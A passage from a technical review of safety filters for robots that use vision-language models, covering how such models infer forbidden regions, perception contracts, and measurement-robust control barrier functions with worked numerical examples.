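Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, go further and define the true failure set as the one "in the human's mind", which makes the speaker the authority on whether a constraint is valid. This is reasonable for an expensive rug, which is off limits because its owner wants it to be, but less so for a coffee spill, which makes the floor slippery whatever the speaker thinks.

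Even when a speaker has a clear region in mind, the region that software infers can depend on the speaker's wording. Santos and colleagues described the same workout area in a simulated living room with several phrases and compared each inferred region with the true one. For "floormat and weights", the inferred region had 0.83 times the true area, so at least 17% of the workout area remained open to the robot. For "exercise station", it had 4.04 times the true area and covered most of the room. A ratio close to 1 does not show that the region is right, because a region of the correct size can be in the wrong place.

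An instruction may also refer to something that is not there. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes a test in which the constraint required a robot arm to grasp a cube of a certain colour, but the object of that colour was a cylinder. The arm followed the colours and took the blocks in the right order in 64% of runs. The paper acknowledges that whether the arm should have refused depends on what the user meant.

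The filter in that paper learns from many simulated attempts, and each attempt must be labeled according to whether the robot broke the rule. To test whether a vision-language model could serve as the failure function, the team showed eleven models 250 images of failures and 250 of acceptable states. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 95.2% of the acceptable states correctly but only 56.4% of the failures. Six of the eleven scored between 50% and 54% overall, barely better than chance, mostly because they almost never reported a failure. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of the failures but also reported failures in 64.4% of the acceptable states. The team concluded that the models were not reliable enough and computed failures from the simulator's record of where everything was.

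The prompts in this test stated the rule, which was to leave certain objects undisturbed, but the models could not tell whether the robot had broken it. The result therefore concerns their accuracy in detecting violations and leaves open how well they would choose a rule. It also supports CORE's division of labour, in which the model identifies which objects matter and how, and a geometric calculation determines whether the robot is inside a forbidden region.

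### Testing validity when people disagree

Testing whether a model chooses the right rules requires deciding what those rules are, and one option is to base them on distance. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) labelled 34,912 frames from recordings of three robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, largely by the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. They then asked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort the frames into the same three categories. No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

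The labels depend on a rule about safe distance, and that rule varies between recordings. A robot 0.55 m from a pedestrian is labeled unsafe in one set, where the limit is 0.6 m, but only potentially unsafe in another, where it is 0.5 m. Farooq and colleagues left these limits out of the prompt to avoid giving away the answers, so a model could fail on a frame because it misjudged the distance or because it applied a different limit. Such low recall probably has more to do with perception, since the prompt did list contact and extreme proximity as unsafe. In either case, the test measures agreement with a distance rule and would not reveal that a rule about wet floors was missing.

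The ASIMOV benchmark covers a much wider range of hazards. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built it from hospital injury reports and pictures of homes and offices to which image generators had added dangers. In one item, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway, and the question is whether it would be undesirable to put up wet-floor signs, or to leave without doing so. Few people would disagree about that answer, but others depend on the robot's role. Picking up a chainsaw to cut through a table leg is wrong for a robot butler but may be right for a demolition robot.

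Sermanet and colleagues measure desirability, which they say is subjective and can differ between people. They settle the labels by a vote. Their best result, 84.3% agreement with the human labels, came from a model whose prompt included a "constitution", a list of rules that software had generated from the data. They decline to recommend any one constitution for general use, because rules need adapting to local law, culture and administration.

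A majority vote produces a usable label but hides how much the annotators disagreed. Suppose five annotators consider whether a robot may pass a wet-floor sign when the floor looks dry, and three say yes. The label is then "acceptable", and a model that lets the robot through is scored as correct, although two of the five consider this unsafe. A stricter test would use only the states that every annotator accepts. If annotator i regards Sᵢ as the safe set, the intersection of all the Sᵢ lies inside each of them, so a robot that stays in it is safe by every annotator's standard. But adding annotators can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and a single annotator with unusual views can exclude a whole corridor. Choosing a threshold in between, such as forbidding any state that at least two of the five object to, means deciding how many unnecessary stops to accept in order to avoid one accident.

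How to resolve a disagreement between annotators depends on what they disagree about. If they differ on whether the floor is wet, someone can settle it by touching the floor. If they agree that it is dry but differ on whether the robot should wait until a cleaner removes the sign, adding annotators will not help, and the hospital has to decide. The test can then check the model against the hospital's policy instead of the annotators' vote.

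Later work has moved some way towards outside standards of this kind. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports and a taxonomy of operational constraints. Its scenarios are presented as text, images and video. Injury reports are evidence that a hazard is real, whatever annotators think of it, but they record what has hurt people and may omit hazards specific to robots. The part on constraints tests whether the model follows a given safety instruction, so it measures something closer to accuracy than to validity.

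*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied systems, concludes that generalised "common sense" is not enough for specialised deployments, which need domain knowledge. For a hospital robot, that suggests a test set drawn from the hospital's own hazard analysis, with scenes the developers did not see while adjusting the prompt. The test should score where the system places forbidden regions as well as which rules it applies. The ASIMOV questions test whether a model can judge if an instruction is acceptable, and a model could answer all of them correctly in a system that still draws the forbidden patch beside the water instead of over it.

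## Contracts between the perception model and the controller

A developer can score a vision-language model's choice of rules, measure where the software draws its regions and prove a theorem about the filter without knowing whether the whole robot is safe, because each result holds only if the other components meet certain conditions. Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard method for combining these results. It gives each component a contract, which consists of an assumption A about what the component receives and a guarantee G about what it delivers. A component satisfies its contract if G holds whenever A does, so the contract doesn't restrict what the component does when A is false.

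Two components fit together when the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the other, and showing this discharges the assumption. No component can discharge assumptions about the outside world, so these need other evidence, such as tests or a manufacturer's data sheet. The argument for the whole system is complete only when every assumption has support and no assumption is used to support itself.

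*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The contracts require the perception system to report the distance to the car in front within a stated error, the control system to brake fully when that distance is too short, and full braking to slow the car by a given amount. The team proved the control contract in Lean 4, a proof checker, and assumed the braking figure, reasoning that outside tests could establish it.

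For perception, they combined a proof with tests. The car takes the median of three distance readings. The radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow, but the third sensor, a learned camera system, has no guarantee. If the radar and laser readings are both within the error bound, the median is too, whatever the camera's reading. This argument covered 35% of the cases, and the team spent its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, their lower bound on the probability of keeping a safe distance was 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the car as a whole.

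The proof works because the camera's reading makes no difference in those cases. A robot that relies on a vision-language model to notice a wet floor, however, usually has no radar or laser that could override it. Proofs about the other components are getting faster to write. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the proofs for the car by hand, but Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote those for a similar drone example in a few minutes, and Lean checked them. Evidence about perception may soon be the part of such an argument that takes the most work.

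Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that many papers leave the link between perception and safety implicit. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but only 8.5% of the labels they gave to assumptions concerned sensing or perception.

### What each component must promise

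Suppose time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let y(t) be the perception model's output at step t, which may be a distance, a position or a whole perceived safe set Ŝ. M(x) is the set of outputs that the model may produce when the true state is x. E is the range of surroundings, such as light and weather, for which the developers make their claim, and V is the set of states in which they tested the model. Finally, I is a set of states, inside both S and V, in which the controller has to keep the robot. The two components then owe each other the following:

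Perception model: if x(t) ∈ V and the surroundings are in E, then y(t) ∈ M(x(t))

Controller: if x(t) ∈ I and y(t) ∈ M(x(t)), then x(t+1) ∈ I

Because I lies inside V, the controller must keep the robot out of both dangerous states and states where nobody tested the perception model, such as moving so fast that the image blurs or viewing a sign from an angle that makes it hard to recognise.

The model's outputs are good because the controller keeps the robot in V, and the controller can do that because the outputs are good. The argument avoids circularity by proceeding one time step at a time. If the robot starts in I, the perception model's contract guarantees that y(0) is acceptable, the controller's contract then guarantees that x(1) is in I, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. Only the starting point needs separate evidence. If the robot is switched on at an untested viewpoint,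 its safety is not guaranteed, even if both components satisfy their contracts.

### The perception contract

A research group at the University of Illinois has developed M into what it calls a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions. With p for the perception module, c for the controller and F for the robot's motion over one step, they are:

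Conformance: p(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in I and every e in E

Correctness: F(x, c(y)) ∈ I for every x in I and every y in M(x)

Conformance makes M an over-approximation, so M(x) contains every output the module can produce at x and possibly others. Correctness means that the robot stays in I whichever output in M(x) the controller receives. Enlarging M makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder.

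For example, a robot is d metres from a wet patch. Its filter caps its speed at the perceived distance per second and updates ten times a second, so the robot can cover a tenth of the perceived distance between updates. If M(d) contains only readings within 10% of the true distance, the robot moves at most 0.11d per step and never reaches the patch. If M(d) contains all readings within 0.2 m of the true distance, correctness fails, because a robot at the edge of the patch could read 0.2 m and drive 2 cm into it. If M(d) contains every possible reading, conformance is certain but doesn't keep the robot out of the patch, because a robot 0.1 m away could read 2 m, drive 0.2 m and end up 0.1 m inside.

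The designer can repair the contract with the 0.2 m error by subtracting 0.2 m from every reading. Measurement-robust barrier functions, which tighten the filter's condition to allow for a known bound on measurement error, depend on this kind of numeric contract.

### Learning a contract for landing an aircraft

Current tools cannot verify large perception networks, so developers have to estimate M from data. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) does this for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. Two numbers, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun, describe the surroundings.

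The method samples states and lighting conditions, runs the perception software on each and compares its estimates with the truth. A regression predicts the typical estimate for each state, which becomes the centre of M(x). A further regression sets a radius around that centre, wide enough to take in a chosen share of the samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits how far the measured share can exceed the true one. With n samples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

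true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a gap of 1% and δ = 0.1%, n has to be about 34,500, and the team used 40,000 samples. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling. Here the algorithm fits M to the same samples it then counts, so the measured share may be slightly too high.

A contract that fits the data may still be too loose for the controller. The DaRePC algorithm therefore computes every state the aircraft could reach if the perception model could return any output in M(x). If all of these states lie within the boxes, the contract is correct and the algorithm stops. If they all lie outside the box at some moment, it reports a counterexample. Otherwise, it divides the starting states into smaller groups, discards some lighting conditions and learns a new contract for the conditions that remain.

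After 12 rounds, DaRePC had a contract with a measured conformance of 92.4%, above the 90% target. An engineer would have had trouble guessing which conditions it discarded. Most were very dim or very bright, but some were close to normal light, with the sun at an angle where glare hid the runway points. DaRePC also kept some dim conditions in which the sun made up for the weak ambient light.

The team repeated the exercise with a simulated racing drone that estimates its position from a camera, in varying fog and light.

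| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 6 | 12 |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Measured conformance of the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in new simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in discarded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The refinement clearly separated good conditions from bad ones and also found real counterexamples. When the team enlarged the set of starting positions, widening the height range from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, DaRePC classified a group of starting states and lighting conditions as unsafe, and all 30 simulations from that group left the boxes.

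But the theorem requires every output to lie in M(x), and the team only measured how many did. Each simulated landing produced about 1,000 observations, so a conformance of 98.6% leaves about 14 per landing outside the contract. One of the 30 landings left the region that DaRePC had computed, although it stayed within the boxes. The safe landings are therefore test results, not consequences of the theorem, and 30 successes in 30 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. The controller presumably tolerates isolated bad estimates but might not tolerate 14 in a row, and a conformance percentage doesn't show whether the bad estimates were consecutive.

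The drone example also shows why the controller has obligations under the contract. The drone's position estimates depend on the images it has already seen and can become less accurate in rapid turns, so Li and colleagues collected their data along the planned route. The contract therefore describes perception only on that route. A safety filter that pushes the drone off its route to avoid an obstacle may also take it to places where no data support the contract.

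Someone also has to check that the surroundings are in E, which for the aircraft means measuring the light before the approach. The mix of conditions in service also has to resemble the mix in the data, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a separate probability to this assumption, using data collected in the new environment to estimate how likely it is that the old model still describes it.

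### Working back from the output to the state

A contract lists the perception model's possible outputs for each true state. A running robot has only the output, so its controller must use the contract to find the set of true states that could have produced it.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a small neural network to supply such a set for a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad. The network takes the camera's estimate of the pad's position and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. An ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain it, so the training penalises volume as well as misses. The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits inside a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box. Otherwise it moves to the edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, while a version that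 treated each camera estimate as correct failed in nine.

The ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. Most of the perception error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. Raising the camera's buffer from one image to five lengthened the delay and increased the miss rate to 11.05%, although the camera, landing pad and network stayed the same. This change invalidated the contract, even though few people would think of the buffer's software setting as part of the perception model.

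Miao and colleagues use the preimage of a contract, M⁻¹(y), the set of states x for which y lies in M(x). Their method discards any states outside I, picks the riskiest remaining state and gives the controller the reading a perfect sensor would produce there. If the robot near the wet patch reads 1 m and the contract allows an error of 10%, the true distance is between 0.91 m and 1.11 m. The controller acts as if the distance were 0.91 m.

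Their Theorem 1 states that the corrected system stays in I if the perception module conforms to M, the controller keeps the system in I when it receives perfect readings, and any action that keeps the system in I from one state also does so from every less risky state. In the proof, conformance guarantees that the true state is among the candidates, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. An action that is safe in the chosen state is therefore also safe in the true state.

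The premise about risk is natural for the distance to a car in front, because braking hard enough for 10 m is also enough for 20 m. It is harder to meet for steering, because a car at the left edge of its lane and a car at the right edge are equally at risk, but the correction that keeps one in the lane drives the other out. The method can still work if all the states that fit a given reading lie on the same side of the lane. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error to meet the premise, so the premise also rests on experiment.

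They tested the method in a driving simulator, on a car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. One neural network detected the car in front and another detected the lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the networks. The other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%). In the corrected scenarios the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the correction did not work by making the car crawl or stop.

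The team learned the preimage from about 5,000 pairs of true states and readings, and it contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data. They traced all 12 remaining failures to readings whose preimage did not contain the true state. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third, although the networks, roads and weather were the same. The controller evidently affects either how often the car reaches states where the contract fails or how much damage a failure does. A conformance figure measured with one controller is therefore weak evidence about another.

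### What a contract for missed hazards would have to cover

These contracts all concern the position of something the software knows to look for. Open-vocabulary systems, which can detect objects from names supplied while they run, also have to decide what to look for. In *VLSA* (2025), a vision-language model names the objects that may obstruct a robot arm, and a detector and a depth camera then locate them. The model in CORE, the navigation system of Ravichandran and colleagues, likewise identifies the relevant kinds of object before it writes any rule. Each system would need a contract for position and another for naming:

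Position: for every x in I and every e in E, |d̂ − d| ≤ r(x)

Naming: for every x in I, every e in E and every rule k in K, the marked regions cover Uₖ

Here d is the true distance to a named object, d̂ is the measured distance, and r(x) is the permitted error. As before, K is the list of rules that safety requires in the scene, and Uₖ is the region that rule k forbids.

Testers can sample the position contract because they can describe everything in it with eight numbers, six for the aircraft's state and two for its surroundings. The naming contract also covers every hazard that a room might contain, and no fixed list of numbers describes all possible rooms. Testers can photograph many rooms, but they can't cover the range evenly or tell how much of it they have missed. They also need to know K for each scene, and any hazard missing from the analysis behind K would be missing from the test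 as well.

Position errors also have a measurable size. If the estimates are 10 cm worse than expected, the designer can enlarge M(x) by 10 cm and check whether the controller still works. The designer can't add a margin around an overlooked hazard, because the perception model reports no distance or outline for it.

Runtime correction has the same difficulty. Suppose the contract allows the model to sometimes overlook water directly in front of the robot. The output "no hazard" is then consistent with both a clear floor and water at the robot's wheels. The corrected robot acts on the riskiest consistent state, so it would stop in every empty corridor. If the contract instead rules out omissions, the first omission breaks conformance and Theorem 1 no longer applies. Refinement does not easily solve this problem. DaRePC can discard bad lighting because a sensor can measure light, but to discard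 the scenes in which a model overlooks hazards, it would need a measurable feature that distinguishes them.

One response is to limit formal verification to what simple sensors can measure. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) separates image and language processing from the module that chooses the robot's action, and expresses safety constraints through quantities such as laser distances and the robot's pose. This suits collision avoidance, but a laser scanner cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes a similar division, in which large learned models specify and locate the constraints and classical low-level control enforces them. A low-level limit on contact force applies even when the model has specified no constraints, though it would not stop a robot from carrying water over a laptop.

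CORE treats unselected pixels as unsafe by default, so the naming contract has to cover only hazards on surfaces that the model labels safe. Water on a floor is still one of those hazards.

A contract on omission can be tested when it covers a closed list of hazards. A hospital might require the model to mark every upright wet-floor sign of a standard design that is 3 to 7 m away, at least half visible and within a stated range of light levels. Testers could place signs at sampled positions and count the misses. CORE's detection probability m is a probabilistic contract of this sort. The hospital would still be assuming that staff put a sign beside every wet patch and that the list includes every hazard in the building. Tests of the perception model cannot establish either assumption, so the hospital would have to justify the first through its cleaning procedures and the second through its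 hazard analysis.

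## Margins for bounded perception error

If a perception contract bounds the measurement error, a designer can account for that bound in the filter. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a margin from the barrier condition. The margin is large enough that any command that meets this stricter condition at the estimated state also meets the original condition at the true state.

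### The modified condition

The controller receives an estimate x̂ = x + e, where x is the true state and e is the perception error. The error is unknown while the robot is moving, but the method assumes a known bound ε such that ‖e‖ ≤ ε whenever the robot is in S. The bound may depend on the measurement and could be larger for a dark image than for a bright one.

Dean and colleagues focused on errors in estimates of the robot's own state. Their method also covers errors in a hazard's position, provided the state includes the robot's position relative to the hazard. An obstacle 0.3 m nearer than it appears has the same effect as a robot 0.3 m further forward than estimated.

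Let P(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x), the rate at which h changes under a zero command, and Q(x) = ∇h(x)·g(x), the effect of the command on that rate. A plain filter that treats x̂ as correct requires P(x̂) + Q(x̂)u ≥ −α(h(x̂)). The measurement-robust condition is

P(x̂) + Q(x̂)u − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

where ‖u‖ is the size of the command. To see where a and b come from, move everything in the plain condition to one side:

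c(x, u) = P(x) + α(h(x)) + Q(x)u

The robot is safe if c is zero or more at the true state, but the filter can compute c only at x̂. Dean and colleagues assume that P, α(h) and Q are Lipschitz continuous on S, with constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. Since x and x̂ are at most ε apart, P differs between them by at most λ₁ε, α(h) by at most λ₂ε, and Q(x)u by at most λ₃ε‖u‖. In the worst case all three differences lower the true value, so

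c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(λ₁ + λ₂) − ελ₃‖u‖

If the right-hand side is nonnegative, so is the left. Setting a = ε(λ₁ + λ₂) and b = ελ₃ gives the measurement-robust condition, which reduces to the plain condition when ε = 0.

Their theorem guarantees that the robot stays in S if the error bound is correct, some command always satisfies the modified condition, and the controller meets the usual continuity requirement. This guarantee applies to the true safe set because the error bound replaces the containment premise.

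The margin is conservative because it adds up three worst cases that may never occur together, and because each constant has to cover the steepest part of S. The term ‖u‖ also turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve but can still be solved fast enough for control.

### An obstacle nearer than it appears

In the example of the robot driving straight at an obstacle, h is the distance minus 0.5 m, the command is the speed, and α(h) = h per second. Suppose the obstacle appears to be 2 m away but is really 1.7 m away, and the error stays at 0.3 m as the robot approaches. The plain filter permits 1.5 m/s, although the true distance allows only 1.2 m/s. The robot stops when the perceived distance is 0.5 m and the true distance is 0.2 m.

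Under a zero command the distance does not change, so P is zero everywhere and λ₁ = 0. Each metre per second of speed lowers h at one metre per second wherever the robot is, so Q is constant and λ₃ = 0. Only α(h) varies with distance, by 1 m/s per metre, so λ₂ is 1 per second. With ε now set to 0.3 m, a = 0.3 m/s and b = 0. The filter subtracts 0.3 m/s from the permitted speed, which leaves 1.2 m/s at a perceived distance of 2 m, and the robot stops 0.5 m from the obstacle. With the less cautious α(h) = 2h per second, a doubles to 0.6 m/s, but the robot still stops in the same place.

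| True position of the obstacle | Plain filter stops the robot at | Filter with ε = 0.3 m stops it at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m nearer than perceived | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.3 m nearer | 0.2 m | 0.5 m |
| As perceived | 0.5 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.3 m further away | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |

In the first row the error exceeds ε, and the robot ends up 0.1 m inside the margin that the designer wanted.

The term b‖u‖ matters once the robot can move in two dimensions. Suppose a thin post appears to be 1 m directly to the robot's right but is really 0.3 m further forward. Based on the perceived position, driving straight ahead should not initially change the distance, but at 1 m/s the robot is closing on the post at 0.29 m/s. At 2 m/s it closes twice as fast, so the allowance for this error has to grow with the commanded speed.

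### Experiments on a Segway

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. The safe set limited its pitch angle and how fast that angle could change. In the first test, they subtracted 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11°) from every measured pitch angle. From the same starting point, the Segway left the safe set with the plain filter but stayed inside with the robust filter and ε = 0.2.

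In the second test, a model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and pitch from a virtual camera. The Segway again left the safe set with the plain filter, although no error in that run exceeded 0.183. It stayed inside with the robust filter, but the largest error was 0.201, slightly above the assumed ε of 0.2, so strictly the theorem does not cover this run. The team also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss steeper stretches between those points.

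The paper acknowledges that machine learning usually aims for a low average error, whereas the theorem needs an error bound at every state. Since some states tolerate larger errors than others, the paper derives how densely developers should collect training images around each state.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first hardware test, which closely resembles the worked example. A Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a wall of boxes and had to stop within 2 m of its origin, so h = 2 − x. An onboard stereo camera estimated its position, and the team set ε to 0.4 m using motion-capture data. Because a Segway cannot stop instantly, the filter also simulated a backup controller one second ahead.

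With the plain filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the margin, both positions stayed within the limit. The robust filter ran 250 times a second.

### What the margin costs

The filter applies the margin even when the estimate is right. In the corridor with the wet patch, the robot is 0.5 m wide and has 0.6 m on either side of the water. If the walls are known exactly and the edge of the patch is uncertain by ε, the filter leaves a passage of 0.6 m − ε, which is too narrow once ε exceeds 0.1 m. A gap between two uncertain obstacles loses 2ε, so with ε = 0.3 m, a one-metre gap shrinks to 0.4 m.

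A master's thesis at TU Delft, *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025), measures in simulation how much wider than the robot an opening must be for the robot to pass through. The robot had to reach a goal through a row of gaps or a cluttered room, with three versions of the filter and three runs of each. The table gives the average extra width needed.

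| Filter | Gaps | Clutter | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worst-case ε everywhere | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | No |
| ε that varies with location | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | No |
| Varying ε, local Lipschitz constants and a supervisor | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | Yes |

When the robot stops making progress near an obstacle, the supervisor reduces both the margin and the speed limit. The full system cut the required clearance by 65.2% among the gaps and 68.5% in the clutter, without a collision. Most of the reduction came from letting ε vary, which alone cut the clearance by 54% and 62%. Letting ε vary keeps the original guarantee if the local bounds are correct. The supervisor weakens that guarantee because it shrinks the margin by ignoring the steepest slopes in the data used to estimate the Lipschitz constants. Van Dolderen proves the worst-case guarantee only for the setting that ignores none of these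 slopes.

Even with the full system, larger perception errors made the gaps too narrow for the robot to pass through. When the largest ε rose from 0.3 m to 0.45 m and then 0.6 m, the clearance the system needed rose from 0.34 m to 0.51 m and then 0.65 m. The robot reached the goal only when the largest ε was 0.3 m.

A large ε can also leave the filter with no command that satisfies the condition. If the post appears 0.5 m away and the error may be 0.6 m, the post could be on any side of the robot, and no direction is certain to increase the distance. Dean and colleagues show that a suitable command exists as long as

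ε < max{ ‖Q(x̂)‖/λ₃ , (P(x̂) + α(h(x̂)))/(λ₁ + λ₂) }

The first expression is large when the effect of a command is known accurately enough for a strong command to help, and the second is large when the robot has plenty of room and does not need a strong command. *GUARDIAN* (2026) compares several robust filters and includes a simulation in which the error exceeds this kind of threshold and the optimisation fails.

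### Later refinements

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) builds a robust filter without using ε. Instead of a + b‖u‖, the filter subtracts a term such as γ₁‖Q(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖Q(x̂)‖², where the designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. The size of the error affects only what the theorem guarantees. For errors up to one threshold, the robot stays in S, and for errors up to a higher threshold, it stays in a somewhat larger set. If the commands have no limits, such a filter exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does.

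They simulated a robot in a corridor two units wide. The planned path strayed beyond the edges, and an artificial error made the robot appear closer to the centre than it was. The plain filter failed at an error level of 0.1. Filters with both terms kept the robot in the corridor up to a critical error level, but with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error level of only 0.1, the robot hardly left the middle. Raising γ₁ and γ₂ further can reduce the error the filter tolerates, because the commands then change sharply with small changes in the estimate. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adjusts these parameters while the robot drives, to avoid unnecessary caution, and tests the method outdoors on a tracked robot.

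*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two kinds of filter. Filters that evaluate the condition at x̂ and subtract a term tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Filters that require one command to be safe in every possible state become too cautious when it is unclear on which side to pass an obstacle. The paper proposes a compromise that takes the worst case of P + α(h) over all possible states but evaluates Q only at x̂. The software then checks whether the chosen command leaves enough margin for the possible error in Q. If it does, the barrier condition holds at the true state. If not, the robot may still be safe, but its safety is not certified.

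Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to supply a smaller margin, which has no formal guarantee. With this margin, a four-legged Unitree Go2 got through a field of obstacles where drift in the position estimate had caused a collision when the robot used a standard filter.

### Errors that no margin covers

Developers usually have to estimate ε from data. One method is conformal prediction, which sets a radius large enough to cover a chosen share of the errors in a calibration sample. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, obtains a radius of 0.0742 from 500 simulated runs, with a permitted miss rate of 5%.

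Such a radius is not a strict bound. Van Dolderen's ε is three standard deviations of simulated noise, which covers 99.7% of errors by the usual rule. At 50 readings a second, about five readings in a 35-second run would fall outside it. As with a learned contract, the data must also match the conditions of use. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) states this requirement as exchangeability, which means that new cases must be statistically interchangeable with the calibration cases. A radius measured in a matt-floored office may be far too small for a polished hospital floor in low sun. If the hazard can move, ε must also grow with the age of the image.

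*ATOM-CBF* points out that the true error can far exceed a fixed ε when an image is unlike the training data, and that earlier work had checked its bounds mainly on simple models or constant offsets. Its filter scales ε with an uncertainty score, such as the disagreement among several separately trained networks. Developers find the largest ratio of error to score in calibration data, after removing outliers, and multiply each new score by that ratio to get ε. If the ratio is 2 m per unit, a score of 0.1 gives ε = 0.2 m and a score of 0.3 gives ε = 0.6 m. The filter kept a car and a four-legged robot safe in simulation, but it works only if the score rises when the error does. If all the networks overlook the same puddle, the score stays low despite the error.

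No finite ε covers a hazard that the perception model fails to detect. A designer could record an undetected obstacle as infinitely far away, but the error would then also be infinite, and a margin large enough to cover it would forbid all movement.

The same problem appears when the error concerns regions. If every point of the forbidden region Uₖ lies within ε of the marked region Ûₖ, enlarging Ûₖ by ε covers Uₖ. But if the software marks nothing, Ûₖ is empty and stays empty when enlarged.

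An unstated rule is even further outside the method's scope, because Dean and colleagues treat h as known and only x as uncertain. If the rule about water above a laptop is missing, the robot's position estimates for both may still be accurate to the millimetre. The correct ε and the margin are then almost zero, but h permits the spill. To allow for overlooked hazards, a designer needs a detection probability, such as CORE's m, instead of a distance.

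## Safe sets that change late and in jumps

A filter that relies on a vision-language model receives a new Ŝ every few seconds, and each Ŝ describes the scene when the camera took the image. The verdict age is the time since the camera took the image used for the latest judgement. The barrier theorem assumes that ĥ stays fixed while the robot moves, so switching to a new set can break the proof, and so can the delay before the switch.

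### Sets that change smoothly

If the safe set changes gradually, the repair is simple. Let ĥ depend on time as well as on the state, and let ∂ĥ/∂t be the rate at which it changes at a fixed state. The barrier condition becomes

∂ĥ/∂t + ∇ĥ·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(ĥ(t, x))

Suppose the obstacle in the running example, 2 m away with a margin of 0.5 m, is a trolley rolling towards the robot at 0.5 m/s. Then ∂ĥ/∂t = −0.5 m/s, and the filter caps the robot's speed at 1 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. Once ĥ falls to 0.5 m, the robot may no longer advance, and at the edge it has to retreat at 0.5 m/s.

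Breeden and Panagou (2022) prove in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Online Safety Critical Control* that a changing set stays invariant under this kind of condition. Their proof requires the function to be absolutely continuous, which permits kinks but rules out jumps. They also present a method that looks ahead along the robot's planned path, which requires knowing where the obstacles will be over the next few seconds. A robot can estimate where a trolley is heading, but it has no comparable way to predict which hazard a vision-language model will identify next.

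When the model first recognises a wet-floor sign, ĥ at a nearby spot may fall from 3 m to 0.5 m in one control step. A designer could remove the jump by blending the old function into the new one over about a second. The theorem's guarantee would then apply to the blended set, which still includes part of the wet patch for most of that second.

### The jump condition

Suppose updates arrive at times t₁, t₂ and so on, and the filter uses Ŝₖ and ĥₖ from tₖ until the next update. The ordinary theorem covers each interval separately. If the robot is in Ŝₖ at tₖ and suitable commands exist, it is still in Ŝₖ at tₖ₊₁. But the proof for the next interval needs the robot to start in Ŝₖ₊₁, which is a different set. The guarantee therefore carries over only if the following holds at every update:

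ĥₖ₊₁(x(tₖ₊₁)) ≥ 0, and from that state onwards some available command always satisfies the barrier condition for ĥₖ₊₁

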